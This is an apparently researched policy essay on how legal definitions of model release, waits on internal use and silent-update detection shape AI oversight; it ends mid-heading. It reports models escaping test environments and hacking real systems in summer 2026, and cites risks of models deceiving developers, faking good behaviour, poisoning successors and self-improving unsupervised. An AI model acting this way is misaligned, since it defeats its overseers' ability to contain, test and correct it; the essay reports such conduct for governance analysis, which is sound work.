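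Voting on answers is clearly a form of evaluation, so such an entry would very likely fall within SB 53's exception. That seems reasonable for most models, because visitors can't choose the unnamed model and few people will come to depend on it. But the exception would apply equally to 27 variants, and anyone with a browser could use them.

The entry is harder to classify in the EU. A developer might supply the model to the leaderboard's operator in the United States, which offers it to Europeans on a website. Under the European Commission's guidelines, if a company outside the Union builds a model into a system and puts that system on the Union market, the model counts as placed there too. The model's developer is its provider unless the developer has clearly and unequivocally excluded use in the Union. However, the Blue Guide's treatment of pre-production testing suggests that the model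 has not been placed on the market.

Google's launch of Gemini 2.5 Pro is a clearer case, because the company was offering the model as a product. It released the model as "experimental" on 25 March 2025, first to paying subscribers and developers, and within days to free users of the Gemini app. Google had not published a model card, its report on a model's safety and capabilities. Tulsee Doshi, a product leader for Gemini, told TechCrunch that experimental releases let the company gather feedback before a full launch, and that a card would follow when the model became generally available.

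Google published the card on 16 April, 22 days after the launch, and declared the model generally available on 17 June. It had been charging developers for a preview version since early April. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking safety commitments it made at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. Their complaint and Google's defence depended on different release dates. The card was late if a report was due at first public access, but two months early if it was due at general availability.

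No timing rule covered Google's launch, but the "experimental" label would make little difference under the present rules, because neither the EU's definition nor SB 53's has an exception for experimental products. Google did want feedback, as every developer does, but it would have had trouble showing that feedback was its primary purpose when it was promoting the model as its most intelligent yet and selling subscriptions that included it.

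### Previews for selected customers

In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to a few dozen organisations, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, to find and fix flaws in important software. It decided not to make this version generally available. A definition based on general availability would never have required a report on the model, even though it was the most dangerous one the company had built up to then. SB 53 probably did require one, because the partners were using the model to examine their own code. The difference had no practical effect here, since Anthropic published a long system card when it announced the model.

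Two months later, at the US government's request, OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 to vetted groups only, with a broader release expected about a week later, according to 赵's *白宫加速制定AI模型发布标准，前沿模型发布受限将成常态？*, a Chinese account of Financial Times reporting. On 12 June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had placed Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 under export controls, which restricted access for people abroad and for foreign nationals inside the United States. The government lifted the order less than three weeks later.

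A developer could also keep its strongest model in preview while advertising what it can do. Suppose a testing firm ranked such a model first on a public index while only selected customers could use it. The model would not yet count as released under a rule that required general availability.

China's rules would not cover most previews limited to selected firms, because those firms are not the public. In the EU, whether a preview counts as release depends on where the customers are. A preview for American banks does not place the model on the Union market, but adding one commercial customer in Frankfurt probably would.

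### Launching outside the EU first

A developer can also delay the European date by launching elsewhere first. Google opened its Bard chatbot to Americans and Britons in March 2023 and to users in the EU only in July. If a company did the same with a new model today, a Californian report would be due by the first launch, while its EU duties as a provider would mostly begin months later. Europeans could read the Californian report in the meantime, so they would lose little information from the delay.

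A developer has less control over the release date if it sells access to other companies. If an American customer builds the model into an app and sells the app in Spain, the model counts as placed on the Union market from the day the app goes on sale there. When the developer has clearly ruled out European use, the app's maker becomes the model's provider instead, though it may know very little about how the developer trained the model.

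| Case | EU: placed on the market? | State laws: deployed? | China: covered as a public service? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A/B test on 1% of users | Probably, if the model comes from a new training run | Probably not, if the test is small and has an end date | Yes, if it includes users in mainland China |
| Anonymous leaderboard entry | Unclear | Probably not | Probably, if people in mainland China can use the site |
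| "Experimental" product open to subscribers | Yes | Almost certainly | Yes, if offered in mainland China |
| Preview for selected firms | Yes, if a commercial customer in the Union has access | Yes, unless they are mainly testing the model | No |
| Launch outside the EU first | Only when the model, or a product containing it, reaches the Union | Yes | Only if the launch includes mainland China |

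### The White House framework and the October draft bill

The two federal proposals of 2026 count from different events. Trump's June executive order counts back from the day a developer plans to give a model to "other trusted partners". The voluntary framework that implements the order could have changed that starting point, but it was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News. Wang (2026) reported in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* that officials had not disclosed the testing metrics or a start date either.

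Summaries of the order differ on which release the government preview should precede. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* describes the order as asking companies to share previews with the government before they release models to the public, which is later than release to partners. For the imaginary developer in the first section, with a limited preview on 1 April and general availability on 15 April, the full 30 days would begin on 2 March under the order's wording and on 16 March under CBS News' description. The period could also be shorter, because 30 days is the order's maximum.

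A company that picks the later date faces no legal consequences. The government gets no authority to approve or block launches (Tech Times, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*, 2026). The GPT-5.6 episode suggests that a request can still be effective, at least when the government has just shown it is willing to use export controls.

Anthropic drafted the October proposal and circulated it in Congress, and Politico published the draft on 16 October. Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, described it as a translation of Anthropic's policy ideas into legislative language for a small number of congressional offices, in a statement quoted in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The draft has a compute threshold of 10^25 operations, a tenth of the states' figure, and a revenue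 test of $500 million, according to *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (Rijo, 2026).

Under the draft, a court could halt a model for 45 days. Unlike a waiting period, the 45 days would presumably start with the court's order, whatever stage the rollout had reached. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026) describes the power as covering a model's "release or use", so a judge wouldn't need to decide whether a preview or an A/B test was a release.

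Anthropic's bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, explains that the Commerce Department would have to make a detailed case to a federal court, which would decide every question without deferring to the department or to independent evaluators. The court would also have to consider the harm an order would do to the developer, users and the public. To stop a model before launch, the department would need to know about the launch in advance and have its evidence ready.

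The definition of release would still matter for the documents developers must publish. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, the set of proposals behind the draft, calls for system cards and for regular risk reports, which developers can publish on a schedule without a release to trigger them. If Congress passed the draft, it would override the state laws on frontier AI, including their definition of "deploy", so any gap in the federal wording would apply nationwide. Cimino has said Anthropic will revise the pre-emption clause because it was "not precise enough". The rival FRONTIER Act, which members of both parties introduced in July, would also override those laws. It would require model cards and independent audits, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

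### Counting from the first outside access

A legislator could close these gaps by dating release from the first time anyone outside the company uses the model. The developer would have to finish its report, and any waiting period, before the first A/B test or preview. It could no longer postpone its duties by calling a model "experimental" or keeping it in preview indefinitely. An inspector could also establish the date fairly easily, because the company's logs and contracts show when its first customer got access.

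The main objection is that such a rule puts cautious launches at a disadvantage. The EU's Code of Practice lists staged access as an example of a safety measure, including limiting API access to vetted users and gradually widening it in response to monitoring. Suppose two developers finish their reports on 1 March and a law requires a 30-day wait. One wants to give 50 vetted firms access for a month before opening the model to everyone, and the other wants to skip that step.

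If the wait is required only before general availability, the first developer can run its preview during the wait, and both developers can launch publicly on 31 March. If the wait is required before any outside access, the first developer can't begin its preview until 31 March and its public launch moves to 30 April, while the second developer still launches publicly on 31 March. Under that rule, the first developer loses a month of sales to its rival for being careful, which gives it a reason to drop the preview.

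The public could also lose information, because a report written before anyone outside has used the model can't include what the first customers found. A preview can also give defenders a head start, which was the purpose of the Mythos preview.

The strength of this objection depends on the source of the danger. If the danger is strangers misusing the model, a preview for 50 vetted firms adds little risk and should face few requirements. The same is true of harms that grow with the number of users, such as GPT-4o's flattery. But if the danger is that the model might act against its user's wishes, one customer that gives it access to important systems may be enough to cause harm, so the report should come before the preview.

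A rule could divide the duties between the two dates. The developer would send a regulator a short notice and its main test results before the first outside access, then publish the full report and complete the wait before opening access to the general public. The preview could run during the wait if the rule limited its length and number of customers. Under a 90-day limit, a preview like Baidu's would have counted as a release after the third month. This is more complicated than a single date, but it removes most of the penalty for staged access without leaving previews unregulated.

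### Users, payment or general availability

Lawmakers could instead ignore outside access until it reached a certain scale. The EU's AI Act already uses such a threshold when the Commission considers whether to designate a model as having systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the market once 10,000 registered business users in the Union have access. A release threshold of 10,000 users would exempt the Mythos preview and small A/B tests but cover a test on five million people.

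The number of users is a reasonable measure for harms that spread through ordinary conversations, but a poor guide to the risk of catastrophic misuse, which may take only one capable attacker. Users are also hard to count. A company that buys API access is one customer to the developer but may have a million users of its own, and only the developer and that company know the figures.

Payment is easier to check, since developers publish prices and keep invoices. It would be a bad trigger on its own because many people use chatbots without paying. Under a payment-only rule, Google could have offered Gemini 2.5 Pro to free users for months without that counting as a release. The EU's definition avoids this problem by covering free supply if it is part of a commercial activity.

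General availability is the easiest date for outsiders to see because the developer announces it. But the developer also decides when to announce it, and may have little reason to hurry. Google kept the "beta" label on Gmail for more than five years, until July 2009. By then, tens of millions of people used the service.

Lawmakers could keep most of that visibility by defining release by who has access, whatever the developer calls the launch. A model would count as released once a member of the public could receive its answers without the developer first vetting them. The experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro would have met this test on its first day, but the Mythos preview would not. An inspector could often check by opening an account. A/B tests and leaderboard entries would also count, so the rule would need a small exemption for tests, with a cap on users and duration. The rule would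 also have to specify what the developer must check when vetting applicants, because otherwise it could approve everyone who ticked a box.

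## Use inside the company before release

Even a rule that defines release as the first outside access lets a developer's own staff use the model before then. People who want AI research to continue see this as the purpose of such a rule, which holds back products but not the work behind them. Critics see it as the main gap, because a company may use its strongest model to help build the next one for weeks or months before release.

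### Why the first use may matter most

*Beware delaying public deployment*, a summer 2026 post on a blog of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, describes the danger of a company using a new model internally for AI research. The model helps build a more capable successor, which the company then releases to the public. If the first model has goals that its developers didn't intend, it may pass them on to the successor. A safety test before the public release would come too late, because by then the successor may be able to fake good behaviour.

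Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) says that a misaligned model could, for example, start a "rogue deployment" inside a company or try to poison its successor there. METR, which also tests AI models, warned in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) that even storing a powerful model's weights could be an unacceptable risk, since somebody might steal them. Rules about how a company uses a model would not prevent such a theft.

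Anthropic's staff had the first version of Mythos from 24 February 2026, and four months later the company had still not released the model to the public. Brinton, in *If it's not safe for the public*, used a METR chart to estimate that Anthropic's internal models led its public ones by an average of about five points on a capability index from late February to late September 2026.

*Beware delaying public deployment* tentatively recommends against delaying a public release without also slowing development and internal use. It lists SB 53 and the EU's AI Act among the rules that could widen the gap between internal use and public release. This objection is weak for SB 53, because a developer may publish its report on the day of deployment and loses only the time it takes to write the report. The objection is stronger for a 30-day wait, during which staff would work with a model that nobody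 outside the company could study. Even then, a delay may be worthwhile if the danger is outsiders seeking help with a bioweapon, since the post concedes that delay probably reduces that risk in the short term.

### When internal use counts as placement in the EU

The European Commission's guidelines treat some internal use as placing a model on the market. Their ninth example covers a developer that uses a model internally, either for work essential to something it supplies to others or in a way that affects people's rights in the Union.

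A developer that used an unreleased model to screen job applicants in Dublin would have placed it on the market, even without supplying it to anyone, because the screening would affect the applicants' rights. A model that ran the safety filter behind a public chatbot would probably also count as placed on the market. Writing code is harder to classify. Anthropic's models write most of the company's code, but a particular unreleased model is hardly essential if last month's model could do the same work a little more slowly. Research on the next model, the use that worries critics most, fits the example even less well and is probably not covered, because nobody outside the company is receiving the product yet.

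Where it does apply, it makes the placement date much earlier. The imaginary developer from the first section would have placed its model on the market on 1 March, when its staff started using it, and would have needed every document required at placement by that day.

The Commission may also learn about a model before anyone can use it. A provider should estimate the training compute before the large pre-training run starts, and an estimate above the threshold for systemic risk starts the two-week deadline for notifying the Commission. The notice must include the estimate, to two significant figures, and the method used to calculate it. The guidelines don't require the provider to include a launch date or its plans for using the model internally.

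### The research exclusion and the escaped agents

In summer 2026, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and other companies got out of internal test environments, and some hacked real systems while pursuing an objective, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). By mid-October, the Commission had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models. Some lawyers thought a research exemption excluded such testing from the Act, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month, according to Reuters.

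The lawyers' argument rests on the Act's exclusion for models used in research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. A checkpoint that a company is testing months before launch seems to fit this exclusion exactly. If the checkpoint isn't legally a general-purpose model, its developer has none of the duties that apply to such models. The Commission's guidelines can't change this, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

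There are at least three replies. First, the exclusion ends when a model is placed on the market, and under the lifecycle rule a later checkpoint from the same training run is the same model. If the agents ran on such a checkpoint, the exclusion had expired before the test began. Second, the duty to notify the Commission before training is complete would make little sense if every model still in development fell outside the Act. But that duty could apply only to models a company intends to sell, and notifying the Commission about compute is a much lighter obligation than containing an agent. Third, a company that relied on a model to run a public service while also testing it would have trouble describing its use of the model as research.

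The case for the exclusion therefore looks strongest for the first checkpoints of a new run that a company uses only for tests, and weakest for a new version of a model already on sale. But some problems start in those early checkpoints. Apollo Research concluded that recent incidents, such as the one involving Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, arose much earlier in development than the final checkpoint, so tests of that checkpoint could not have caught them.

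### California's reports on internal use

SB 53 sets no preconditions for using a model internally, but it requires large developers to publish a safety framework that covers such use. Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers* (2025) explains that the framework must describe how the developer manages catastrophic risk from internal use, how it reviews its risk assessments before it deploys a model or decides to "use it extensively internally", and how it secures unreleased weights. The law does not define "extensively", so a company could argue that a trial by a few hundred engineers doesn't qualify.

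Every three months, the developer must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. It can set another reasonable schedule if it tells the office in writing. If the imaginary developer sends a summary on 28 February, the day before its staff start using the new model, the next is due on 28 May, six weeks after general availability.

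California requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 15 days and indicate whether it involved internal use. A loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. If an agent broke into another company's server and hurt nobody, the incident would probably count only if the agent had deceived its own developer to get around controls, in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. Such deception doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to provoke it. The escapes of summer 2026 may therefore not have required a report in California.

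SB 53 also protects employees who assess such risks if they report a specific and substantial danger to the public. For internal use, this protection may be more useful than the summaries, since outsiders have few other ways to learn about such use.

### Proposals for a wait before internal use

Several proposals from 2026 would delay companies' internal use of new models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), included a waiting period among his principles for legislation. He wants to prevent what he calls full recursive self-improvement, in which models build their successors without human intervention or understanding. Companies have long used AI for mundane parts of research, such as writing code to filter data, so a law would need to distinguish this work from full recursive self-improvement. Amodei, as quoted by Lifland (2026) in *Reacting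 to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, suggests using time to make the distinction. For perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, a company couldn't use a model with "significantly greater capabilities" to improve the capabilities of future frontier models. An agency could lengthen the period substantially.

The restriction covers only using the model to improve future models. During the wait, staff could still use it for accounting or customer support, and the company could apparently sell it. But somebody would have to decide whether an engineer who asked the model to speed up a piece of software was using it to improve a future model.

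Anthropic has committed to try a 14-day version itself. In the same essay, Amodei announced a six-week delay, which CyberScoop described as a delay to the latest model's release and Lifland described as a delay to a pre-training run. The accounts may differ because Amodei also wrote that Anthropic had recently held back new models from general release and limited the internal use of another. A law that required only that a company "delay the model" could mean delaying its release, delaying its pre-training run, or limiting its internal use.

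The AI Futures Project had already suggested a much longer wait in August. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) would let companies use a model for AI research only after a set time, "perhaps 9 months", had passed since it finished training. This was one of four options, and the project stressed that its ideas were still rough. The wait would slow research and also delay the point at which models are capable of sabotaging it.

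### Anna Wang's design

Anna Wang's *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (11 November 2026) proposed a more detailed rule. The developer would send an auditor the hash of a checkpoint, and for at least X calendar days after that could use the checkpoint only for safety testing. X would start at 10 and might rise to 90, because some problems take longer to find in more capable models, including problems that appear when models work in swarms, have memory or carry out long tasks.

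The rule would cover a model family as soon as any of its checkpoints, with or without post-training, was substantially more capable than the last model to complete its waiting period. A minimum capability level would exclude harmless models. The developer would make the first judgement about coverage, and would face a penalty if it claimed that a model was not covered and later found that it was.

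Continuing to train a checkpoint's own weights would not count as internal use. Wang considered blocking the next round of training too, but rejected the idea because developers would have an incentive to test fewer checkpoints if each test paused training. Research on better methods would also continue during the pause, so capability might jump when training resumed.

In an emergency, the auditor could authorise early use of one named checkpoint, but only to respond to a specific incident. In Wang's example, a model is already causing damage, and its developer has just trained a patched model that could counter it. The legislature or a standards body would then confirm or revoke the permission. A rollback such as OpenAI's in April 2025 would not normally need this exception, because the older version would already have completed its waiting period.

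Wang's design could require a waiting period for the exact checkpoint that staff will use, or accept one that began with a "sufficiently similar" earlier checkpoint. She prefers to tie the wait to each checkpoint's own hash. Suppose the wait is 30 days and a developer files a checkpoint on 1 March. On 25 March, the developer corrects a fault with a little more training and files the result. Staff can use the faulty version from 31 March but the corrected one only from 24 April.

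If the earlier checkpoint could start the clock for both, staff could have the corrected version on 31 March. Someone would then have to judge whether the two were similar enough, which can't be determined from a hash. Even a little extra training can change a model's behaviour a great deal, as happened with the GPT-4o update. A reasonable compromise would be to let a correction use the earlier date only if the auditor agreed, and always to compare it with the checkpoint that went through the full waiting period. Without that comparison, a developer could keep using the earlier date for a long series of checkpoints, each similar to the last, even after the newest no longer resembled the one that had waited.

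### A model whose training never stops

All these waits are easy to picture when a company finishes training a model before using it. They are harder to picture when a developer trains one model continuously and saves a checkpoint every Monday, say.

| Proposal | The wait starts when | If training never stops |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei, 60 to 90 days | The company has a significantly more capable model | Small steps may never trigger it |
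| Anthropic, 14 days | Anthropic has a new frontier model | It depends on what Anthropic counts as new |
| AI Futures Project, perhaps 9 months | Training ends | Read literally, staff can never use the model |
| Wang, 10 to 90 days | The auditor receives the checkpoint's hash | Staff get every checkpoint, but late |

Under Amodei's wording, as with the thresholds for reassessment, small improvements avoid the wait if the developer compares each checkpoint only with the previous one. Suppose instead that the developer compares each checkpoint with the last model to complete a wait. If each weekly checkpoint scores 2% higher than the one before and the law treats a 10% gain as significant, the fifth is about 10.4% better and has to wait. With a 14-day period, that checkpoint becomes the new baseline in week seven, and staff can use every checkpoint up to the ninth without a further wait. The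 tenth has to wait again. The rule would therefore keep researchers from using the latest checkpoint for only two weeks in every five.

The AI Futures Project's rule depends on when training ends, but a continuously trained model has no end to its training. Treating each saved checkpoint as a finished model would solve this, and staff would then work with a model at least nine months old. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, Lifland and Dean (2026) offer an alternative that doesn't require an end to training. Companies could use models no more capable than the ones they had trained X months earlier. This rule would depend on capability scores, however, and a developer would gain from understating the new model's scores.

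Wang's rule works best when training has no end, because every checkpoint still has a filing date. With weekly filings and a 30-day wait, the newest model available to staff would always be between 30 and 37 days old. After the first month, staff would get new versions as often as before. The developer would have four or five checkpoints under test at any time, or about 13 with a 90-day wait. The rule would also have to keep covering a model family after its first checkpoint completed the wait. Otherwise, small updates could fall outside the rule, as they do under Amodei's wording.

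Her exemption for continued training is the harder problem. A model in reinforcement learning already learns from its own answers. It could also write its own practice problems and grade its own work, and all of this might count as training its own weights. The rule would stop the model from helping engineers write better training software, but a developer that relied on self-training could continue. Amodei's wording has a related gap because it protects "future" models. If a law borrowed the EU's lifecycle rule, every later checkpoint from the run would count as the same model, leaving no future model to protect.

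### Public release as the start of the wait

Two writers would reverse the usual order by requiring companies to release a model publicly before using it for internal AI research. Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, supports Amodei's waiting period but would require the company to offer the model to the public during it. The company could not use a model to help build its successor until the public had used it for at least 90 days. Brinton would also restrict internal AI research to publicly released models, but without a fixed number of days.

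These rules would close the gap between staff and public, and give outsiders time to find faults before the developer used the model to help build the next one. But while a company that must report before release gains by dating release late, under Patel's rule it would gain by dating release early, so it might describe a test on 1% of users as public deployment. The law would also have to specify whether a new checkpoint behind the same alias inherits the old one's 90 days.

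A model such as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic judged too dangerous for general release, could never contribute to research under either rule. Brinton's title presents that as common sense. That is less obvious when the danger is misuse by outsiders, because a model that finds software flaws for anyone who asks may be reasonably safe when only a few hundred supervised employees can use it.

### Cost and competition

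The obvious objection to an internal wait is that it slows useful research. Wang's version holds up more work each day than Amodei's, because it blocks all ordinary work with the new checkpoint, including work unrelated to AI. But under Wang's version an auditor only has to decide which tasks count as safety testing, not which ones improve future models.

The forecast delays are modest. Lifland estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days, in force from January 2027, would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. A 14-day wait would postpone them by about two weeks and four weeks respectively. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) forecast that superintelligence, a later milestone, would be delayed by 126 days with a 60-day wait and 37 days with a 14-day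 one. Research would continue with the best model that had already completed its wait, which is only slightly weaker than the newest one.

Both estimates come from the AI Futures Project's modelling, so their rough agreement is not independent confirmation. Lifland also assumed, "generously" as he put it, that the wait would apply to every incremental improvement. If it applied only to significant ones, the delay would probably be shorter. These figures weaken the objection that the policy is too burdensome, but they also weaken the case for it, since Amodei had hoped that pacing might gain "even an extra year or two".

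A company could obey a rule delaying internal use on the computers that auditors watch and break it on others. Lifland (2026) therefore argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that enforcing even a delay requires outside auditors to verify how a company uses its computing power. Filing a hash shows that the developer had chosen a checkpoint by a certain date, but an auditor would still need access to the company's systems to know whether staff had started using it early.

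A company that waits alone may fall behind competitors that don't, and CyberScoop reported that Amodei did not want Anthropic to stand by while others passed it. If Anthropic sold a new model during its own 14-day wait, a rival could try to use that model for research that Anthropic's staff had to postpone. Lifland and Dean distinguish lags that apply only to internal use from uniform lags that also apply to outside use. A uniform lag would keep rivals from using the model for this research before Anthropic's staff could, but the public would also wait longer for the model.

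A national law would bind American rivals but not Chinese ones. According to *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei responds that the United States has other ways to restrain China and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts that advantage at about nine to one in computing power, which he considers more important than a research lead of a few months. Lifland and colleagues add that slower American progress would also slow China, since Chinese companies would have weaker models to distil and less valuable methods to steal.

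That last argument supports a wait on internal use better than it supports Patel's amendment, which would make the strongest models available to foreign competitors sooner. A wait of two or three months seems acceptable if the computing advantage is anywhere near Parrack's figure. Nine months is riskier because it leaves more time for export controls to fail or for China to pool its chips, both risks that Parrack considers.

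## Detecting an update that was not announced

Enforcing a rule on internal use requires an auditor inside the company, but when a model is already in service, its millions of users can sometimes notice a change themselves. They noticed GPT-4o's flattery almost at once. Most updates are less conspicuous, and even an unchanged model varies its answers to the same question. An outsider who suspects a silent update therefore has to show that the answers differ by more than chance would explain.

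### Comparing answers from two dates

The basic method is to send the same prompts several times on each of two dates and test whether both sets of answers could have come from the same model.

Suppose an auditor collects 50-token answers to the same prompt in March and again in June. On average, two March answers have the same token in 20 of the 50 positions, as do two June answers, but a March answer and a June answer match in only 12. The auditor adds the two within-month figures and subtracts twice the cross-month figure to get a score of 20 + 20 − 2 × 12 = 16. An unchanged model would score about zero. To check whether 16 could be due to chance, the auditor shuffles the answers at random between the two months, recalculates the score, and repeats this 1,000 times. If fewer than 50 of the shuffles score 16 or more, a difference this large would arise by chance less than 5% of the time,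 and the auditor reports a change.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) developed a test of this kind in *Model Equality Testing*. In simulations with 25 prompts and about ten answers to each, it detected a median of 77.4% of alterations such as quantisation, with a false-alarm rate of 5%. They then tested 31 commercial endpoints (addresses where a company serves a model) that offered Meta's Llama models in summer 2024. Eleven gave answers that didn't match the weights Meta had published, and each audit cost less than $1.

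Meta's published weights provided a trustworthy reference. For a model whose weights are secret, the only reference is a set of answers stored before the change, so an auditor who starts collecting answers after users complain is too late.

### The dispute over GPT-4 in 2023

Earlier work compared test scores. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) asked the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 whether each of 1,000 numbers was prime. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. The study showed how much a model could change in three months under one name, though it did not uncover a silent update, since OpenAI offered both versions as dated snapshots.

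The first version of the study used 500 numbers, all of them prime. In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor added 500 composite numbers. They found that the March model nearly always guessed "prime" and the June model nearly always guessed "composite", so neither could tell the two apart. They argued that a model gets its capabilities from pre-training, and that later fine-tuning mostly affects which capabilities it displays.

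In the later version of their paper, which gave the figures above, Chen and colleagues included composites and still found a large drop. Their results may differ from Narayanan and Kapoor's because of the numbers each group chose. Chen and colleagues drew composites at random, and most such numbers are divisible by 2 or 3, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor removed any with a factor below 30. The June model had also largely stopped following the instruction to reason step by step, and its average answer shrank from 638 characters to about four, so it may have kept the ability to identify primes but stopped using it.

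Different answers are evidence that something has changed, but they don't show that the model can do more than before, which matters for any rule that depends on capability.

### Monitoring for cents a year

Some APIs return the model's highest probabilities for each token position along with the token itself. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, sent the single letter "x", asked for one token in reply, and averaged the returned log probabilities over repeated requests. In experiments on 290 altered versions of five small open models, this method detected changes as small as one step of fine-tuning on one example. They estimated that hourly monitoring would cost $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $146 for Gao and colleagues' test.

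They monitored 189 real endpoints over more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models. They found none at OpenAI's 19 endpoints. When they asked four companies about earlier suspected changes, two did not reply and two declined to give details. The method also works only with APIs that return probabilities, and only 23% of the endpoints they could reach on the marketplace OpenRouter returned them.

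*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a later method that needs only the text of the answers. It uses prompts on which two tokens tie as the model's most likely output. With the API's randomness setting at its minimum, the model returns each token about half the time. A tiny change to the weights can break the tie, so that one of the tokens stops appearing in the answers.

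Collecting more answers lowers the risk of a false alarm. With two equally likely tokens, three answers will all be the same 25% of the time (2 × 0.5³) even if nothing has changed. With ten answers, that falls to 0.2%. To keep costs down, the researchers used five prompts with three answers each, and they estimated that hourly monitoring would cost $2.20 a year. Over 23 days they found lasting changes at eight of 53 endpoints. A public changelog directly confirmed one of these changes: the hosting company Together AI had redirected an old Mistral model's name to an entirely different model.

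These results may not carry over to the models that timing rules cover. The researchers excluded expensive endpoints from a wider survey of 131 endpoints. They found usable prompts at 78% of the rest. The method failed at two endpoints that hid the model's reasoning, as developers of leading models often do.

The tests that take the fewest resources to run are best at detecting the changes that matter least in law, such as a single step of fine-tuning. That step produces new weights, but no existing rule would treat it as a release.

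### False alarms and missed changes

An auditor who tests an endpoint every hour runs 8,760 tests a year. With a 5% false-alarm rate, an unchanged model would set off about 438 alarms. Chauvin and colleagues avoided this in their 2025 study by reporting a change only when the score was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average.

A strict threshold removes alarms due to chance, but not those due to real changes in the equipment or settings. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that sends 800 short requests at a time. In December 2025 it flagged a change at the hosting company Parasail, which confirmed that it had switched hardware providers after a machine failed. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that reduced the cost of an audit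 to between $0.003 and $0.048 by asking models to choose from short lists, such as letters or numbers. The test was good at telling 16 models apart, including recent ones such as GPT-6 Luna, but a change of settings could also trigger it. A regulator could reasonably use such an alarm as grounds for questioning a developer, but it would be weak evidence for a fine.

Tests also miss changes. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) found that when only 20% of answers came from a substituted model, Gao and colleagues' test detected the change no more often than it raised false alarms. The test in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) did better with mixed traffic. It uses ordinary-looking prompts, so a dishonest provider would struggle to recognise them and send them to the original model. However, it requires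 a local copy of that model. Passing a test therefore does not prove that nothing has changed. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), an audit of companies that resell model access, cautions that a pass covers only the samples tested.

An auditor who uses the API may also be testing something different from what the public gets. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) held 20-turn conversations with ChatGPT and with the API aliases that OpenAI provides for evaluating ChatGPT's behaviour. GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour, such as flattery and reinforcing delusions, through the API as in the app. When the researchers tested the GPT-5 alias again two months later, the balance of harmful and helpful behaviour had reversed.

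A model's reasoning can also hide a change. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) fine-tuned a small reasoning model on medical advice, varying the share that was subtly harmful. With reasoning off, the model's behaviour worsened steadily as that share rose, but with reasoning on, it looked no different from that of a model trained only on correct advice until the harmful share reached 90%. An auditor therefore has to test with reasoning both on and off. Kaplan's method can detect shifts of a few percentage points in specific traits, which makes it more useful than the inexpensive monitors for judging whether a change matters.

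### Finding an A/B test on 1% of users

A small A/B test is harder to find than a full replacement because most accounts still get the old model. If the developer picks 1% of accounts at random, the chance that all of an auditor's n accounts are left out is 0.99ⁿ, which first drops below 5% at n = 299. An auditor therefore needs 299 independent accounts for a 95% chance that at least one is in the test. For a test on 0.1% of accounts, the auditor needs 2,995.

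The auditor still has to work out which of the 299 accounts are in the test. On average, about three will be. If the auditor tests each account with a 5% false-alarm rate, about 15 others will look changed by chance. Keeping the risk of even one false alarm across all 299 below 5% requires a false-alarm rate of about one in 6,000 per account, so the auditor needs more answers from each. Even 250 requests per account add up to nearly 75,000, and the A/B test may last only two weeks. In Kirgis and colleagues' study of the ChatGPT app, research assistants copied the messages across by hand.

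The accounts also have to be independent, but a developer may block or group accounts that share a payment card or network, often for good security reasons. If the developer assigns the new model by message instead of by account, only 1% of each account's answers will come from the new model, far below the 20% at which Gao and colleagues' test failed. The developer's own records are a much better source for the date of an A/B test.

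### What a filed hash can prove

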